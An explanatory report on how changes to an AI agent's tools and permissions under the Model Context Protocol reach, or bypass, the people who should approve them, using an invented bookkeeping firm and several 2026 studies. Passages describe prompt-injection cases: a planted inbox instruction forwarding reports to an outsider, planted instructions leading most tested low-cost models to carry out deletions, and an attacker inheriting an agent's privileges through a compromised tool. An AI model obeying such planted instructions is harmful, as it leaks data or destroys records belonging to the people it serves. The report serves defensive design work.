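# Who must be told, and who must approve, when an AI agent's tools or permissions change

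## What counts as a change to an agent's capabilities, and who is involved?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works towards a goal over several steps, choosing and carrying out each one. Definitions vary. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a Singapore government agency's guidance for organisations that deploy agents, lists features that most agents share, namely some independent planning, decision-making and action towards a goal set by a user.

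A language model by itself only produces text. To read a mailbox or pay a bill, it needs tools, which are functions in other software that the model can call. A permission limits what the agent may do with a tool, for example by letting it read the entries in a ledger but not change them. Tools and permissions together determine what IMDA calls the agent's action-space, the range of actions open to it. IMDA distinguishes this from autonomy, which is how far the agent decides for itself how to act within that range.

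Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. The protocol's *Architecture overview* describes a host application, which runs the model and is where the user works, and one or more servers, which are programs that offer tools to the agent. For example, the code editor Visual Studio Code can be a host and connect to the official server of the company Sentry, which runs on Sentry's own platform. When the host requests the available tools, the server returns a list that gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which formally defines the values the tool accepts. A weather tool might accept only a location. The model picks a tool from the list, the host forwards the call, and the server carries it out. Whoever runs the server can therefore change what the agent can do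 without modifying the agent itself.

### The bookkeeping firm

This example is invented, but the setting is realistic. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* includes an endorsement of MCP from Intuit, which makes accounting software. A bookkeeping firm has set up an agent for its clients on a developer's platform. Clients submit invoices, and the agent enters them in the ledger and emails the firm's staff when a figure looks wrong. It sends email through an outside company's connector. The connector could send only to the firm's own addresses when the firm approved it. The outside company then releases an update that lets the same tool send to any address.

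After the update, the agent can email a stranger an invoice containing someone's name, home address and bank details. Before, the worst it could do when emailing an invoice was send it to the wrong bookkeeper. Nothing appears to have broken, because every email the agent used to send still goes through. IMDA gives email to external parties as an example of an action that is hard to reverse, unlike scheduling a meeting, which an agent can easily change.

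This can happen even when the agent makes no mistake of its own. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) staged a very similar case. A reporting tool could send only to a team address until an update gave it a wider choice of destinations. A message in the inbox contained a planted instruction to forward reports to an outsider. When the host accepted the update without question, the report was sent. The test used a script that always obeyed the instruction in place of a language model, so it shows what the software allows but does not measure how often a real agent would obey.

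### The parties

People usually describe responsibility for an AI product in four layers. The developer builds the model or the agent product. The operator, here the bookkeeping firm, configures the agent and offers it to users. EU law calls an operator a "deployer" when it uses the system under its own authority. The users, here the firm's clients, give the agent its tasks. Affected persons don't use the agent but bear its effects. Here they are the people named in the invoices, such as an electrician who once rewired a client's office.

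This picture leaves out the maker of the email connector, the only party that changed anything. That maker is a tool supplier, an outside party that provides a tool the agent can call. IMDA does include "tooling providers" in its diagram of the value chain, along with model developers, platform providers, system providers, deployers and end users. But the chain stops at the end user, so the electrician is missing. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, advises developers, vendors and operators, and treats outside tools mainly as components for them to verify. One organisation can hold several of these roles. For example, a firm that writes its own connector is both operator and tool supplier.

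Leaving out the supplier matters because suppliers often change what they provide. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry, a catalogue from which users can install them, and compared successive versions of the 8,900 that had more than one. Just over half had changed their description, software packages or network address. About 41% had at some point changed the meaning or destination of an entry while keeping its identifiers the same. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, examined the tools across 9,273 versions of 515 servers. By the latest version, suppliers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%.

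The ecosystem changes less than these numbers suggest. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official registry for 89 days and found that about three-quarters of the entries never changed. Only 11.9% changed within 30 days, and the most active 5% of servers produced 61% of all the changes. The two registry studies are closer than they look, because Kraishan's figure is half of the servers with several versions, which is roughly a fifth of the whole registry. At Bharti's 30-day rate, an operator whose agent uses ten typical servers should expect about one of the ten entries to change in a month. Both studies probably understate how much the tools change, because the registry does not hold tool definitions. A supplier could rewrite every tool on a server without changing its entry.

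It is far from settled which of the five parties should decide about a change. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop of thirty experts in March 2026. Its questions for future research include who has the authority to suspend or revoke an approval, and how oversight duties change when someone updates an agent or connects it to new tools.

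### The grant and the tools on offer

When the firm approved the connector, it agreed to a tool that emails its own staff. *The MCP Tool List Grew Mid-Session and Your Agent Called a Tool*, a post on the software blog tianpan.co, distinguishes between a grant, which is what an approver has agreed the agent may do, and an inventory, which is what the connector can do today. The two match only until somebody changes one of them. A tool added to the inventory after the approval is not part of the grant, even if the server will run it.

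According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the July 2026 specification, a server's set of tools may change over time and may vary with the caller's permissions. A call includes the tool's name and inputs but doesn't identify the version of the list that the approver saw, so the grant has to be recorded elsewhere. In the design that Ameur and colleagues propose, the host's side stores the server's identity, a fingerprint of the input schema as it stood at approval, and any limits the approver placed on the inputs. Software can then compare the current tool with the approved one. Without such a record, people have to rely on memory to know what was approved.

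An approval can go out of date even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose the connector's other customers had asked to write to people outside their own companies. The maker's engineers add the feature and run the usual test for a safe update, which is to check that all the old calls still work. The update passes because accepting more addresses doesn't break any of them. Ameur and colleagues found 580 backward-compatible changes in the release histories of 39 server packages, and 412 of them let a tool accept something it had not accepted before. Most of the 412 were minor, but the researchers judged that at least 76 affected an input with real authority, such as one that sets where data goes or how a command runs. A few servers accounted for most of those 76.

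A change that looks alarming may be harmless. Kraishan found 370 servers that had moved to a different internet host while keeping their registered name, and considers most of the moves routine migrations. But the registry and the software that relies on it could not distinguish a routine migration from a hostile takeover.

Operators can also let an approval become outdated. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to avoid friction and reviews the agent's permissions only at first deployment. They also warn about software that checks permissions only at start-up and then relies on an outdated "allow".

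### Kinds of capability change

A capability change is any change in what the agent can do, whether through its tools, permissions, connections or underlying model. It is a widening if it lets the agent do something the existing grant did not cover. The table gives one example of each main kind of change at the bookkeeping firm, along with the party that makes that change.

| Kind of change | Example | Who makes it |
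|---|---|---|
| A tool added | The email connector gains a tool for deleting messages | Tool supplier |
| A tool's inputs widened | The "send" tool accepts any address | Tool supplier |
| A permission raised | The agent could read the ledger and can now edit it | Operator |
| A connection shared with another agent | A debt-collection agent starts using the same mailbox connection | Operator |
| The model replaced | The platform moves the agent to a newer model | Developer |
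| Behaviour changed behind an unchanged description | The connector starts keeping a copy of every message | Tool supplier |
| A permission withdrawn | A client cuts off access to its bank statements | User |

Added tools are common. Ameur and colleagues counted 907 in the releases they compared. They are fairly easy to spot because a new name appears in the tool list. It is easier to overlook a change that lets an existing tool accept more inputs. For example, Desktop Commander is a server that lets an agent run commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, one of its tools took a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also let the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. After that change, a rule about safe commands that was written for one shell is no longer enough to determine what the agent may run.

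Changing an agent's tools can also affect how well it does its existing tasks. Liu and colleagues gave twelve models the same tasks before and after simulated tool updates. Task fulfilment fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding and modifying tools caused the decline, while removing redundant tools made almost no difference. An operator may therefore want to know about an update even if it doesn't change what the agent is authorised to do.

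A comparison of tool lists can miss a raised permission or a shared connection, because either may leave the tool's definition unchanged. Sharing is the subtler change. In the procurement scenario, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent and trust its actions implicitly. An attacker who takes over one low-risk tool in its workflow then inherits the agent's privileges and can alter contracts and approve payments. The scenario is hypothetical, but it shows why a connection that was acceptable for one agent should be reviewed again when a second agent starts using it. The firm approved the mailbox for questions about invoices, and nobody has considered whether a debt-collection agent should have access to it.

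When the developer replaces the model, the tools and permissions stay the same, but the agent may use them differently. Operators often deal with such replacements late. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* cites earlier research which found that, when providers retired hosted models, most of the observed users switched to another model only after the retirement date, even though old requests had stopped working. By contrast, in one of IMDA's case studies, the team that built a report-drafting agent at the accounting firm PwC Singapore watches for model changes and handles them through its standard change process rather than leaving them to end users.

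A change in a tool's behaviour is hardest to detect when the tool's description stays the same. In staged tests by Ameur and colleagues, such changes got past every rule they tried. One of those rules was pinning, which records the approved version of a tool, usually as a hash (a short fingerprint of the text), and treats any difference as a change. Pinning misses these changes because an identical definition produces an identical hash. The operator then depends on the supplier's word or on watching what the tool does.

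Withdrawing a permission can do harm if nobody is told, even though it creates no new way to leak an invoice. An agent that can no longer read a client's bank statements may leave payments unmatched while the firm assumes the work is getting done.

### Informing, acknowledging, approving and recording

If someone at the firm says after the connector's update that the firm "knew about it", they could mean any of four acts, each of which can happen without the others.

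Informing means sending a message that something has changed or is about to change. If the connector's maker emails its release notes to the firm's general inbox, it has informed the firm, even if no one opens the email. MCP's change notifications also inform in this sense, since the server sends them to other software without requiring a response.

An acknowledgement is the recipient's confirmation that the message has arrived. An assistant who clicks "Got it" on a banner has acknowledged the update but has not agreed to it, and probably has no authority to do so.

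Approval is a decision by a party with the authority to accept or refuse the change. In the scheme Ameur and colleagues propose, the software suspends a tool whose inputs have widened, and the approver may then accept the new version, tighten the limits on its use, or refuse it. Jenkins and colleagues argue that effective oversight requires a person or organisation to have the power to intervene, enough access to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures to follow. A partner at the firm who clicks "Accept" on a notice reading "Connector updated" has the authority but doesn't understand the change, because the notice doesn't mention outside addresses.

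Recording means keeping evidence of what changed and who decided. IMDA lists human approvals among an agent's controls and treats logging as a separate component. The separation makes sense because a log can be complete even when no person has been told of a change. For example, the software that Ameur and colleagues built writes a signed receipt for each of its decisions, including those where it finds no widening and carries the old approval over without asking anyone.

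Approving a change also differs from approving a single action. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and many of the firm's clients might well see a prompt before an email goes out. A client who confirms one message to an outside address has not decided, on the firm's behalf, that the agent may write to outsiders from now on.

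## Where does a change notice go today?

When the maker of the bookkeeping firm's email connector releases its update, the connector can announce the change through MCP to the host application, here the program that runs the firm's agent. That program can fetch the new tool definition and pass it to the model within seconds. The agent can then email any address. Nobody at the firm has to read or approve anything first.

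### From the server to the model

Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), a chapter of the July 2026 specification, and the chapter on tools together define the path of a notice:

1. The server declares whether it sends notices when its tools change. It is free not to.
2. The host opens a long-lived connection to the server and lists the kinds of notice it wants. If it leaves out changes to the tool list, the server must not send any.
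3. The server replies with an acknowledgement that lists the kinds of notice it will send.
4. When its list of tools changes, the server should send the notice. "Should" marks a recommendation.
5. The host requests the tool list again, and the server returns the current one.
6. The host gives the new definitions to the model, which picks a tool and fills in its inputs accordingly.

The notice contains the name of the event and a number that identifies the subscription, but not which tool changed or how. The list that the server then returns doesn't mark what is new. To find out that the email tool now accepts any address, the host would have to keep the old list and compare it with the new one, which the specification doesn't require.

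The acknowledgement in this exchange also differs from a person's, because the server sends it before any change has happened and it confirms only which notices the host will get. According to Model Context Protocol's documentation for Python developers, a server that announces a change never needs to check whether anyone is listening. If no host has subscribed, no host receives the announcement. At most, the connector's maker can see a host request the list again, which doesn't show that any person saw the change.

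No person appears on this path. The specification's diagram of the message flow shows only the model, the server, and the client, which is the part of the host that talks to the server. Model Context Protocol leaves the user interface to application developers, but recommends that applications show which tools the model can use and ask for confirmation before operations. A host could follow both recommendations without telling the user that a tool had changed. Its settings page would list the email tool in its new form, and a bookkeeper who had forgotten the old form would see nothing unusual.

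On the specification's overview page, Model Context Protocol states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool" and that users should understand what a tool does before authorising it. The page gives "must" its binding sense only in capital letters, and these principles are in lower case. According to the page, the protocol cannot enforce them. They cover the use of a tool but not changes to it after the user has consented.

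Even the software does not always act on the notice. In the thread *MCP* on the Cursor code editor's forum, a user reported that Cursor's command-line program ignored the notice and kept the old tool list until a restart. Another participant replied that the specification implied that a host should fetch the list again but did not require it. Under the clearer July 2026 text, a notice makes the host's stored list out of date, and the host should replace it the next time it needs the list.

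A host can't protect the firm from a change by ignoring notices. The server may already be running the new version, and the host will load the new definition when it next starts. The host gets no notice then, because a server sends notices only over connections that are open when the change happens. If the connector changes overnight while the firm's program is closed, the program loads the current list in the morning.

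Some changes never trigger a notice because they leave the tool list as it was. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compares releases of DBHub, a server that gives agents access to databases. In read-only mode, version 0.22.2 carried out a call that altered the database, while version 0.22.6 rejected the same call in all five test runs. If a supplier rolled back to the earlier version, its customers would lose that protection, and fetching the tool list again would not reveal the change.

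A notice can also come too late. The same researchers found that a hosted agent could hold a call the model had already written while the server's tools changed. For example, given only a name for a new code repository, version 1.4.0 of GitHub's server would create a private one and version 1.3.0 a public one. A call the model wrote for version 1.4.0 could publish a company's code if version 1.3.0 received it.

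### What the July 2026 revision changed

MCP's maintainers released the current version of the specification on 28 July 2026. Developers had asked for servers that were more reliable and easier to scale (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In earlier versions, the host and server began with a handshake and kept a session open. The current version removes both. Each request now carries the details the server needs, so any copy of the server can answer it.

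A server may no longer vary its tool list from one connection to another, or change it as a side effect of an earlier request. It may still vary the list with the caller's permissions. A reviewer at the firm who requests the list with the agent's credentials and settings should therefore get the same list as the agent.

Notices, however, became easier to miss. Hosts now have to opt in to each kind. Model Context Protocol also removed a mechanism that redelivered messages after a broken connection, according to its changelog. When the connection to a locally installed server drops, the host has to subscribe again, because the server keeps no record of earlier subscriptions. The host never receives notice of changes announced in the meantime.

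The revision also gave hosts a way to keep up with tool changes without notices. Every tool list now comes with a freshness hint, the number of milliseconds the host may treat the list as current. The example in Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) is 300,000, or five minutes. The hint is "not a guarantee", and a server may change its tools before then. Once the time is up, the host should fetch the list again when it next needs it, but the specification advises against using the hint to schedule background checks.

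Suppose the connector's maker releases the update on a Friday evening, and the firm's host relies on freshness hints alone. The agent is idle all weekend. On Monday a client submits an invoice, and the host finds that its tool list has expired and fetches the new one. The agent can use the wider email tool in that same task. Because the agent gets the new definition as soon as the host fetches it, there is no natural pause in which to ask anyone.

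*SEP-2549* (McCaffrey, 2026) introduced the hints because many hosts and servers had trouble keeping long-lived connections open, and because servers whose tools rarely changed still had to support the machinery for notices. It kept notices in the protocol because they take effect at once. These reasons are sensible if the aim is for software to have an up-to-date list. But a server can now comply with the specification by sending only hints, which carry even less information than notices because they don't show that anything has changed. The proposal's security discussion covers hosts that keep an old list for too long, but not hosts that adopt a new one too readily.

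Hosts may ignore caching hints. Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, part of the documentation for Python developers, gives a default of zero milliseconds, so the list is out of date as soon as it arrives. A host may then fetch the list every time it needs it. That keeps the model's information accurate and also shortens the time between a supplier's change and the agent's first use of it.

Most servers have yet to adopt the revision. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, sent test requests to 1,000 randomly chosen remote servers from the official registry in October 2026 and again in November. Among those whose protocol version they could observe, 79.7% responded only to the old protocol in October and 72.9% in November. Of 422 old-protocol servers observed both times, 27 had added the new protocol, and 16 of those belonged to a single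 domain. The percentages leave out servers that require a login, which made up more than a quarter of the sample and would probably include a business email connector. Since the specification sets no date for retiring the old versions, hosts may have to support both for years.

### What eight products did when a tool's inputs widened

Ameur and colleagues examined what happens when clients receive a change notice. Their survey, dated 30 September 2026, covers three software development kits (SDKs), which are libraries for building agents, as well as four host applications and one security scanner. The researchers built a test server with a file-reading tool. Mid-session, the server removed the restriction confining the tool to a sandbox and added an input for a web address where data could be sent, but kept the tool's name and description the same. The server then sent the standard notice,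 and the researchers had each client they ran fetch the new tool list and make a call that only the new definition allowed.

| Product | Version | How they examined it | Result when an approved tool's inputs widen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP TypeScript SDK | 1.31.0 | Ran it, read the code | Passes on the new list only if the developer has written code to receive it; sends the wider call |
| MCP Python SDK | 2.2.0 and 1.27.0 | Ran it, read the code | Passes on the notice only if the developer has written code to receive it; sends the wider call |
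| Vercel AI SDK | 7.0.123 | Ran it, read the code | Uses the new definition silently; an optional check reports that the tool changed |
| VS Code (code editor) | 1.139.1 | Read the code | Keeps the earlier approval |
| Claude Code (coding agent) | 2.1.285 | Read the documentation | Refreshes the list; permission rules match tool names |
| Claude Desktop (chat application) | 2.16120.0 | Read the documentation | Not determinable |
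| Cursor (code editor) | 3.22 | Read the documentation | Not determinable |
| mcp-scan (security scanner) | 0.4.2 | Ran it, read the code | Gives no warning, because it compares only the description |

When a tool changes, none of the six products whose behaviour the researchers could determine prompts anyone to approve it again. Claude Desktop and Cursor are closed products, and their documentation doesn't explain what happens in this case.

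The survey by Ameur and colleagues shows fairly firmly that common building blocks don't ask for re-approval by default, but it is weaker evidence of what the user of a finished product would see. The researchers ran the three SDKs and the scanner, but they only read the code of VS Code and relied on documentation for the other three applications. An SDK has no screen on which to ask for approval, so its result mostly shows that whoever builds an application with it has to add that step. Of the six, only VS Code and Claude Code are programs in which a person works with an agent, and the researchers ran neither.

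VS Code stores an approval under an identifier derived from the tool's name, and Claude Code's permission rules also match tool names. If the firm had allowed a tool named "send", the permission would still apply after the update because the name hasn't changed.

Vercel's optional check reports any change to a tool's definition, but it gives the same report for a corrected spelling as for a new destination. The scanner mcp-scan compared only tool descriptions, and its makers removed that check in version 0.4.6. Some gateways, programs that sit between a host and its servers, are stricter. MCPProxy's *Tool-Level Quarantine* describes one that withholds a changed tool until someone approves it again.

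### A design that informs the model and not the user

Some suppliers no longer rely on hosts to handle notices properly. MCProspero's *RFC 001* describes a system, in use on its agent platform, that tells the model about changes directly. When a host makes a call based on an old tool definition, the server detects this and includes instructions for the model in its reply.

The model's response depends on the update. If only the guidance on how to use a tool has changed, the model adopts it and, as the designers put it, "The user never knows." If the update adds tools or inputs and the old calls still work, the model waits for a natural pause and mentions that the user can reconnect to get new capabilities. If the old calls would fail, the model stops and asks the user to reconnect.

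The designers went around the host because, when they wrote, most hosts did not act on the standard notice. They named Claude Code as an example, though its documentation now describes a refresh. Hosts are getting better at picking up changed tools, but this does not inform users of the changes.

MCProspero categorizes changes by whether old calls still work, so the email connector's update would fall into the middle category. The user would be told about new capabilities, but perhaps not that invoices can now leave the firm. At the firm, that user is a client with no authority to approve the change, and the partner who has that authority would get no message.

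Changes to guidance can also matter. MCProspero itself argues that rewording a tool's description changes how a model uses the tool. Suppose the connector already accepts outside addresses, and its maker changes "Use this to query a figure with the bookkeeper" to "Use this to query a figure with whoever issued the invoice". The tool accepts the same inputs as before, but the agent may start writing to electricians and landlords, and under this design the user would not be told of the change.

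The design also relies on the model to pass on any message meant for the user. A host may have trouble telling a genuine update from an attack, because attackers also plant instructions for the model in the text that tools return.

### What the public registry reveals

An operator could watch the public MCP registry for changes instead of waiting for notices. Kraishan's August 2026 census suggests that this would reveal little about what tools can do. Among servers with several versions, 51.1% had changed what they advertise, 40.6% had done so silently, and 4.2% had moved to a different internet host.

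"Silently" means only that the entry's identifiers stayed the same, so the maker may still have emailed every customer about the change. About nine in ten of the silently changed servers had new descriptions, but any rewrite counts, even a spelling correction, and it need not reflect a change in capability. Bharti points out that the registry limits this text to 100 characters and that it is separate from the tool descriptions a model reads. Bharti found that the registry text changed for only 3.3% of servers within 30 days.

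The registry also omits tool definitions, the information an approver would need most. If the connector's maker registered the update, the firm could see a new version number but not that the email tool now accepts any address.

The most serious change the census could detect is a server's move to another host. A program that finds the server by its registered name would then send its traffic, in the firm's case client invoices, to a different computer. According to Kraishan, the protocol does not notify programs that have already installed the server. The firm would therefore have no chance to check whether the move was routine.

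Among the servers that changed at all, the median time from publication to the first change was zero days, though a quarter took about a week or longer. Kraishan concludes that a typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed the same day. That conclusion is too strong for a firm that installs an established server, because the time is measured from publication, which may be long before installation. Bharti found that entries change less often as they get older.

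Servers with silent changes also had about three times the odds of a serious security weakness. This result needs some caution, because it is only a correlation and it comes from a scanner that matches patterns in code. Only 56% of a sample of the scanner's findings held up under a manual check. Kraishan's preferred explanation is that poorly run projects produce both silent changes and weaknesses. If so, the suppliers least likely to announce a change carefully may also be the ones whose changes most need checking.

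### Who asks before a destructive call?

If no notice reaches a person, the last chance to catch a change is when the agent uses the tool. Someone prompted to approve emailing an invoice to an unfamiliar address may well refuse, even without knowing that the tool has changed. The specification recommends such prompts, which can come from the host or the server. The host can ask the user before it forwards a call. The server can use elicitation, which means sending the host a question to put to the user.

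In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined both. They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands, so the firm's email tool would qualify. They sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official registry and had language models classify the tools by reading the code. Two people checked a sample of 60 tools and agreed with the models on the type of confirmation for 58 of them.

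An estimated 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% CI: 82% to 95%). About 70% have nothing at all, and another 20% have only a label marking them as destructive. Most of the remainder require a confirmation value that the model can supply itself. Fewer than 1% ask a person to confirm, through elicitation or another channel.

On the host side, Yao and colleagues had AI agents trace the code of 41 popular open-source products (25 applications and 16 SDKs). By default, 32 of them had no approval step for an ordinary tool call, including all 16 SDKs and 16 of the applications. Of the other nine applications, seven prompt the user, one bases the decision on the tool's labels, and one leaves it to a language model.

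The researchers then paired each of 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 applications and worked out whether a person would have to approve the call under default settings. No approval would be needed in 60.7% of the pairs, or in 74.9% when the SDKs were included. In a related test, four of five low-cost models carried out deletions in response to a planted instruction.

These percentages don't measure how often real calls go unapproved. Each application counts equally, however many people use it, and operators can turn on confirmations that are off by default. The percentages also depend heavily on which applications are included. When Yao and colleagues added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor, the share of unapproved pairs fell from 60.7% to 47.5%. They classified those seven from documentation alone.

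The gap arises largely because server and SDK developers each leave approval to someone else. The developers of a server for the mapping program QGIS turned off its confirmation by default, on the grounds that hosts already check destructive calls. Twelve of the 16 SDKs offer an approval option or a place to insert one, but leave it to the application's developer to use it. An application built on such an SDK with default settings, and connected to the QGIS server, would not ask anyone to approve a destructive call.

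Servers that try to ask the user for confirmation often go ahead when the host can't relay the question. One server in the registry has a tool that deletes an entire database. It asks the user to confirm through elicitation, but deletes the database without asking if the host doesn't support elicitation. Four of the products in the study, including the chat application LibreChat and the OpenAI Agents SDK, neither relay such questions nor prompt the user themselves. Yao and colleagues found 168 destructive tools that use elicitation by default. When the host can't relay the question, 30 proceed anyway, 100 accept a confirmation value that the model can set, and 38 refuse.

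A server cannot detect whether the host has already asked the user for approval, so refusing every time would block some calls the user had just approved. If all destructive tools refused whenever elicitation was unavailable, 71% of the pairs with applications would end in a refusal. Yao and colleagues suggest adding a signal to MCP that lets a host declare that it obtains human approval. A server could then refuse only when nobody had been asked.

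Changing the hosts' defaults would have a much larger effect than extending elicitation to every host. If every host passed on servers' questions, the unapproved share among the 25 applications would fall only from 60.7% to 56.7%, because so few tools use elicitation. If every host prompted unless a tool was labeled read-only or non-destructive, the share would fall to 5.4%, but there would be many more prompts for harmless tools.

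Neither remedy would restore a proper notice of change. VS Code prompts before most tool calls by default, but a user can choose not to be asked about a tool again, and Ameur and colleagues found that this approval remains in force after the tool's capabilities are widened. The supplier writes the labels, so an update that widened the email tool could also relabel it as non-destructive. A host that relied on the label would then stop asking just as the tool became more dangerous. The specification tells hosts not to rely on labels from servers they don't already trust, but the firm trusted this connector when it approved the original version.

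## Which changes need a fresh approval?

Over a year, the maker of the bookkeeping firm's email connector might correct a spelling mistake in the tool's description, limit the size of attachments, and let the tool send to outside addresses. Only the last change needs the firm's approval. Most products now prompt nobody about any of them, so a host that started prompting would need a rule for choosing which updates to hold. It can compare the definition the firm approved with the new one in three main ways.

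### Pinning, compatibility and widening

Under pinning, the host suspends the tool and sends the approver a question whenever the hash of the tool's definition changes. This takes a few lines of code and needs no software to judge what a change means. It catches every edit to the definition, including changes of wording, which can alter how the agent uses a tool even when the inputs stay the same. The drawback is that the firm gets the same question about a spelling correction as about a change involving outside addresses.

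Under a compatibility rule, an update needs fresh approval only if it would break calls that used to work. Engineers already test for this before they release an update. The rule makes most sense where work must not stop. If the connector starts to require a subject line and the agent doesn't supply one, queries about invoices no longer reach the staff, and somebody needs to know. This argument is weaker for agents than for ordinary software, which repeats calls that a programmer wrote in advance. A model reads the current definition and writes each call afresh, so it will often add the subject line itself. The rule also requires no approval for an update that only loosens restrictions, such as the one that allows outside addresses.

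A widening rule requires approval only when the new definition lets the agent do something the old one did not. Ameur and colleagues propose such a rule for tools and point to a precedent in web browsers, which disable an extension when an update adds a permission. The firm would have to approve the change involving outside addresses, but not the changes to spelling or attachment limits. This suits an approver with little time, but the comparison is harder to program and leaves out the wording of descriptions.

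### How the widening rule works

Under the rule, a change can go through without fresh approval only if, for every input that carries authority, the old version already allowed all the values that the new version allows. Ameur and colleagues define an input as carrying authority if its value can change what the action affects, where data goes, on whose behalf the agent acts, or how a command runs. For example, a recipient's address carries authority, but the number of search results per page does not.

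To put this in notation, let S be the input schema that the firm approved and S′ the new one. [S] is the set of all calls that S accepts. K is the set of inputs that carry authority, and π_K[S] is the set of combinations of values that those inputs can take across the calls in [S]. The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". An update then passes silently under each rule if:

- pinning: S′ = S
- compatibility: [S] ⊆ [S′]
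- widening: π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S]

The last two conditions check containment in opposite directions, so an update can pass either one and fail the other. Compatibility requires the new set to contain the old calls, while the widening rule requires the old set to contain the new values. For the email connector, π_K[S] contains only the addresses of the firm's staff and π_K[S′] contains every address in the world, so the update passes compatibility but the widening rule holds the tool. A new limit on attachments makes some old calls fail but gives the agent nothing new, so it fails compatibility and passes the widening rule.

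Desktop Commander's update from version 0.1.34 to 0.1.35 shows how the widening rule treats an entirely new input. The old version rejected any call that contained more than a command and a time limit. The new one also accepts "shell", which can be any text and lets the agent choose the shell. Every call that was valid before is still valid, so [S] ⊆ [S′] and the update passes the compatibility check. For the widening rule, the researchers write ⊥ when the agent leaves an input out and the server decides. The only possible value of "shell" was ⊥ in the old version, but in the new one it can be ⊥ or any text. The new set of values doesn't fit inside the old one, so the host holds the tool.

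A change of shell is worth an approver's time because the same line can run differently in the new one. A semicolon separates two commands in bash, a common Unix shell, but not in the traditional Windows command prompt. A filter written for the command prompt could let through a harmless-looking line that bash runs as two commands.

Removing an input can also widen a grant. Suppose a payment tool requires the agent to name the account to pay from, and the next version drops that input. The server now picks the account, and the approver never agreed to leave that choice to the supplier. The researchers overlooked this case at first. They generated 600 artificial schema changes small enough to check exhaustively. Of these, 330 were widenings, and an earlier version of their rule silently passed 27 of them. Removed inputs accounted for 24 of those errors. The corrected rule passed no widenings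 in that test or in a second one with new changes.

Inputs can also depend on one another. A tool might require either a project's number or its full path until an update removes that requirement. Each input still accepts the same values, but the agent can now leave out both, which checking inputs one at a time would miss. The rule therefore holds the tool whenever the old schema links inputs in this way. It also holds the tool when the software comparison is inconclusive.

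By default, the rule treats every input as carrying authority, so a supplier can't avoid a request for approval by giving a dangerous input a harmless-sounding name. The operator can reduce the number of requests by listing inputs it considers harmless. The researchers also tried identifying authority from input names. By human judgement, a quarter of the inputs this method flagged were harmless, and it found at most 60% of those that carried authority. In one staged test, it missed an update to "env", an input that sets where the agent may install software, because nothing in the name suggests authority.

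Under the published rule, the host holds a tool if the supplier removes a "read-only" label or adds a "destructive" one, but not if the supplier removes a "destructive" label. This is a gap, because removing that label could stop some hosts from prompting the user.

### What each rule costs

To compare the rules on real updates, Ameur and colleagues collected releases of the official MCP reference servers and of the 15 most downloaded third-party servers that run locally and come from npm, a large library of JavaScript packages. They took at most 20 releases per package, dated from January 2025 to September 2026, then installed each one and requested its tool list. Of the 657 releases, 604 responded. These came from 39 server packages and formed 565 pairs of successive releases. Across those pairs, suppliers changed the input schema of an existing tool 1,197 times. These changes included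 the 580 backward-compatible ones described earlier, 412 of which widened at least one input.

| Rule | Re-approvals for existing tools | Widenings passed silently, out of the 412 |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | 2,004 | 0 |
| Pin the inputs only | 1,197 | 0 |
| Widening | 645 | 0 |
| Compatibility | 617 | 412 |

Full pinning produces the most questions, partly because 807 of its 2,004 concern only a description or title. The widening rule produces about a third as many. Its relative advantage shrinks when the count includes the 907 added tools, which every rule treats as new authority. The totals are then 2,911 for full pinning and 1,552 for the widening rule, a little over half as many.

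The compatibility and widening rules send nearly the same number of updates for approval, but mostly different ones. The published counts imply that about 420 of the 645 updates sent for approval under the widening rule would be let through under the compatibility rule. The widening rule also lets through nearly 400 updates that the compatibility rule would send for approval, many of them because they only narrow what the tool accepts. Both rules take about the same amount of an approver's attention, but the widening rule directs it to updates that give the agent more freedom.

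It's less clear how many of those updates deserve attention. The zero for the widening rule follows from its definition, because the same rule determines what counts as a widening. Human judgement gives a stricter measure. Two of the researchers separately labelled 176 inputs and agreed on 84%, and a third settled the 29 disagreements. Their labels show that at least 76 changes affect real authority, which is under a fifth of the 412. All three had designed the rule they were evaluating, and no study has tested how many of its questions a real approver would find pointless. The researchers warn that 645 questions in 21 months still invite rubber-stamping.

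The sample also gives little evidence of how common dangerous updates are. The name-based method flagged 84 changes, 62 of them from two packages. One of these packages, a server for automating mobile phones, added two inputs for file locations to 37 tools. When the researchers repeatedly redrew the sample of packages at random, the flagged share of compatible changes ranged from 3.5% to 25.2%. The sample included only servers that run on the user's own computer, not remote services such as the firm's email connector.

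The number of approval questions would depend heavily on the supplier. Under the widening rule, the official servers produced about one question for every eight updates, and the third-party servers produced between two and three per update. Full pinning would have produced about eight per update for the third-party servers. A host could ask fewer questions by grouping them, so that 37 tools with the same two new inputs need only one decision.

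A simpler rule gets most of the benefit. Under it, a host can pass an update without asking only if every call that the new version accepts was already valid ([S′] ⊆ [S]). On the same releases, this rule would have produced 693 questions. It would also have silently passed 22 changes that the full rule holds. The full rule classes seven of these as widenings and can't decide the other 15. An operator that can't run the full rule could start with this one.

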